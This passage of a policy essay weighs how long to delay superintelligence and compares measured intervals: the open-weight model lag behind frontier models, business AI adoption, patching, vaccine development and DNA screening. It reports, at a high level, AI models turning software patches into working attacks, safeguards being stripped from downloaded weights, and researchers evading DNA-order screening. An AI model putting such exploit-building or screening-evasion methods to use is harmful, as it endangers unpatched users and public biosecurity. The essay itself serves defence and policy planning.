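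People would choose different launch dates, because those who are old or seriously ill may die during a delay, while the young have time to wait for a safer system. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off is a reason to launch earlier, because they have less to lose and often less time left. The best delay would be much longer if people gained little from living past about seventy, but he rejects that assumption for a future in which old people could be healthy.

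He also thinks the timing of a pause matters. Before a deployable superintelligence exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once it exists, they could study it directly and use it to help with their research, so he expects the risk to fall very quickly for weeks or months and then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for a few months or years.

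Christiano argues for slowing down earlier, because he doubts that a company could hold back a very powerful system without somebody stealing it. If he is right, the pause that Bostrom values most may never happen, and speeding up beforehand would sacrifice safety research for nothing. Bostrom recognises that a company can pause alone only while it is ahead, but he warns that enforced pauses can go badly. Governments might exempt military projects, moving the work into secret programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

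In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström described the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expected people to quote it in support of speed without mentioning how much it leaves out. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's viewpoint as the whole truth about ethics, but that it might be part of a better view.

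The largest omission is future generations. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. In the earlier example, where a 10 percent risk halves about every 14 years, the best delay is about a century if only the end of humanity counts and the state risk is McAleese's 0.003 percent a year. Bostrom's formula gives no delay at all if only the lives of people now alive count. Someone who cares about both would want a delay between the two.

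## How much time do defenders and institutions have?

Any calculation of the best delay assumes that extra time makes people safer. Whether it does depends on how soon attackers get a new capability and how long each defence takes to reach the people who need it. The adaptation school also relies on technology spreading slowly through the economy, which is a separate matter from how soon attackers can get it. There are measurements of all three from AI, software security and biology, though those of defences are the patchiest.

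### From the frontier to open models

Once an open-weight model has an AI capability, defenders and institutions have little time left to adapt to it. Anyone who downloads the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines results from many tests into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the highest-scoring open model, found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better, and counted the time since then as the lag. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples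 of the test results. They treated an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples.

That test is generous, and the average lag grows to six months if the open model's central score has to be higher. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5), so by central score it was about five months behind. But the plausible range for its score ran from 148 to 159, so the generous test could count it as level with a newer model.

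Even six months may underestimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and that companies with closed models do not always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month gap into one of nearly eight months. It also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

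For hacking, the best measurement comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a technically minded beginner could do to some that normally require ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June, did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks. In one, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

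AISI's tests cover only hacking, and it warns against using them to draw conclusions about other capabilities. An open model that is close behind closed models in hacking could be much further behind in biology, or closer. The figure is also not a forecast for hacking. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and nobody knew whether open models would match them as quickly as before. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on a well-guarded company.

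Later results show how much the lag depends on the test. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 beat every earlier open model at hacking but was far behind the leading American models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, by the company's own figures, the model was better than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but worse than both at turning flaws into working attacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index that combines several hacking tests.

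A lead of a few months can still give defenders a large advantage. Fist and colleagues write that AI's capabilities in cybersecurity double about every five months. At that rate, an attacker with a model six months behind the frontier has about 44 percent of the capability of a defender with the newest model, though most defenders do not have the newest model.

### From availability to use in business

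Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a record of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives the share that had as 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025, 21.8 percent in late July 2026 and 24.6 percent in early October. If the share kept rising at a constant rate, half of American businesses would be using AI around the end of 2029, though new technologies rarely spread that steadily. Businesses' own plans have been a fair guide so far. According to a Federal Reserve (2026) staff note, more than 20 percent expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June 21.7 percent did.

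The series is short because the bureau keeps changing the question. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains that until November 2025 it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. It then asked about any business function, which raised the figures so much that the older ones are not comparable. Since October 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The first two results with the new name were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the change seems to have confused few respondents.

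The survey also gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. By October about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees were using it. Other surveys give higher figures, so adoption can look slow or fast depending on which figure is used. TechInformed reports that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, and that 78 percent of the labour force worked for a firm that had adopted AI in some form.

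The surveys agree more closely on how shallow the use is. In the Census Bureau's data, 57 percent of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses, who are hardly typical owners. Of those surveyed, 86 percent used AI, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

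Large companies are more likely than smaller ones to be expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion were doing so, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent. Companies are still trying to turn more of individual workers' gains from AI into gains for the business. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* adds that 12 percent of all respondents were expanding agents in IT but only 3 percent in manufacturing.

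Cost explains little of the delay. When the New York Fed asked firms in its region in August 2026 why they had not adopted AI, cost was the least common answer. More than a third worried about privacy or security, a similar share worried about accuracy, and about a third had no staff with the right skills. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that most non-adopters say AI does not apply to what they do. Some of them are probably right, but others may not see a use for AI until their work is reorganized around it, just as some mill owners saw no use for an electric motor until somebody redesigned the mill.

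Even after a technology is adopted, a large gain at one step of a process can easily shrink to a small gain in output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of making a product. If, for example, coding takes up 36 percent of the work on a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job takes 77 percent of the original time and developers can release 30 percent more.

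### Why attackers can move sooner

Misuse can spread quickly even when businesses adopt a technology slowly, because a criminal has no staff to retrain and can tolerate a tool that usually fails. A hospital could not use a diagnostic tool that failed nine times in ten. But if a criminal's attempt costs $1,000 and works one time in ten, a successful attack costs $10,000 on average, which may still be worthwhile.

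Attackers can now use AI to turn software patches into attacks. Comparing the code before and after a patch can reveal the flaw it fixed, but Anthropic says that a shortage of people able to do this used to slow attackers down. Its Mythos Preview model built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Working from 21 Windows patches without the source code, it also built 8 attacks that took full control of a computer.

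Mythos was a restricted model, but Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could do something similar. Z.ai had planned to withhold the model's weights for only two weeks after announcing it in August. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into attacks that need a single click from the victim, for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but Mozilla had not yet shipped them, so even users who installed every update on the day it came out would have been exposed.

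These were researchers' demonstrations, and a real criminal still has to find victims, avoid being caught and collect the money. Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. The article also quotes a sceptic, Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, who points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

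### From a defence to the people it protects

Hospitals and other organisations are slow to fix security flaws even when a patch is available. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws that the US government lists because attackers are known to use them. Once a patch was available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of these flaws, and about 8 percent were still open after a year. These figures predate the latest AI models. They also come from organisations that pay for security services, so the average small clinic may well be slower.

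Automatic updates get fixes to people sooner, but not to everyone. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps the details of a flaw private for several months after shipping the fix, to protect users who are slow to update. This precaution protects them less when an AI model can work out the flaw from the fix.

Vaccines take longer. The record is 326 days from genetic sequence to authorisation, set for Covid-19. In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, proposed a target of having a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The G7 governments backed it. People are protected only once they receive the vaccine, and a year after the first Covid-19 authorisation, fewer than one in ten people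 in low-income countries had received a dose.

Even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic. Suppose an outbreak starts with ten infections and doubles every five days. After 100 days it has doubled 20 times and reached about 10 million people. If masks and air filters slowed the doubling time to ten days, the number would be about 10,000. The vaccine target therefore makes most sense alongside defences that work against any airborne pathogen and are in place before an outbreak.

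DNA synthesis screening has taken longest, and it still had gaps fourteen years after a group of leading suppliers agreed in 2009 to check their orders for dangerous sequences. Nothing obliged their competitors to do the same. In 2024 Kevin Esvelt of MIT and two colleagues reported that they had ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, using simple disguises to get past any screening, and that 36 had sent them. Some of the 36 did screen their orders, so the result reflects how well suppliers screen as much as how many do.

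### Comparing the intervals

| Interval | What researchers measured | Result | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier to wide availability | Lag of open models, general capability | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| | Lag of open models, hacking | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| | Lag of open models, hacking | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
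| Availability to economic use | US businesses using AI | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% | November 2025 to October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| | Large companies expanding AI agents | 27%, rising to 40% | 2025 to 2026 | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| | Effect of AI on software | Coding up by as much as 180%, releases by 30% | September 2026 | Demirer, Musolff and Yang |
| Defence to protection | Patching half of the flaws attackers are known to use | 55 days after the patch | 2024 | Verizon |
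| | Developing a vaccine | 326 days (target: 100) | 2020 | CEPI |
| | Screening DNA orders | Easy to evade after 14 years | 2009 to 2023 | Esvelt and colleagues |

The rows start from different events, so subtracting one from another can mislead. The open-model lag starts when a closed model comes out. The 55 days start when a patch exists, which may be long after the model's release, and the 326 days start when scientists have the sequence of a new virus.

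The figures for business support the adaptation view's claims about the economy. Most American firms do not use AI yet, most of those that do have changed little, and even a large speedup in coding has so far produced only modestly more software. Governments should have years to notice and respond to effects on jobs, although employees of large companies may feel those effects much earlier than the average suggests.

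A defence-first approach best fits the time open models take to catch up when one organisation can both repair a product and deliver the repair. A browser maker with early access to the best model has perhaps four to seven months to find flaws, and can send most users a fix within weeks. It also needs enough people to write the patches, and the open-source maintainers in Project Glasswing had too few. It must also shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, because attackers may now need very little time to exploit a flaw once the fix is public.

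A few months matter a great deal to organisations that install patches by hand. If the number of unpatched systems halved every 55 days, 22 percent would still be vulnerable after four months and 7 percent after seven. Lengthening the lag from four months to seven, the bottom and top of AISI's range, would therefore cut the number of vulnerable systems by about two-thirds, or somewhat less in reality, because the last systems take longest to patch. Only about 16 percent of systems would be patched in the two weeks for which Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3. For hospitals and power companies, this is an argument for a longer delay before open release. They could also replace old equipment before anybody knows which flaws the next model will find.

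For vaccines, preparing early helps more than delaying AI. Slowing AI by a few months, roughly the forecast effect of a waiting period, would not by itself shorten the 326 days. Trial sites, factories and vaccine designs do shorten them if they exist before the outbreak, so somebody has to pay for them in advance.

Voluntary agreements on DNA screening had fourteen years to work, far more time than any proposal for slowing AI would provide. Suppliers that screen pay for it and may lose customers to those that don't, so more time was never likely to get every supplier to screen. A law covering every supplier and benchtop DNA synthesizer could probably achieve more in two years than the voluntary agreements did in fourteen.
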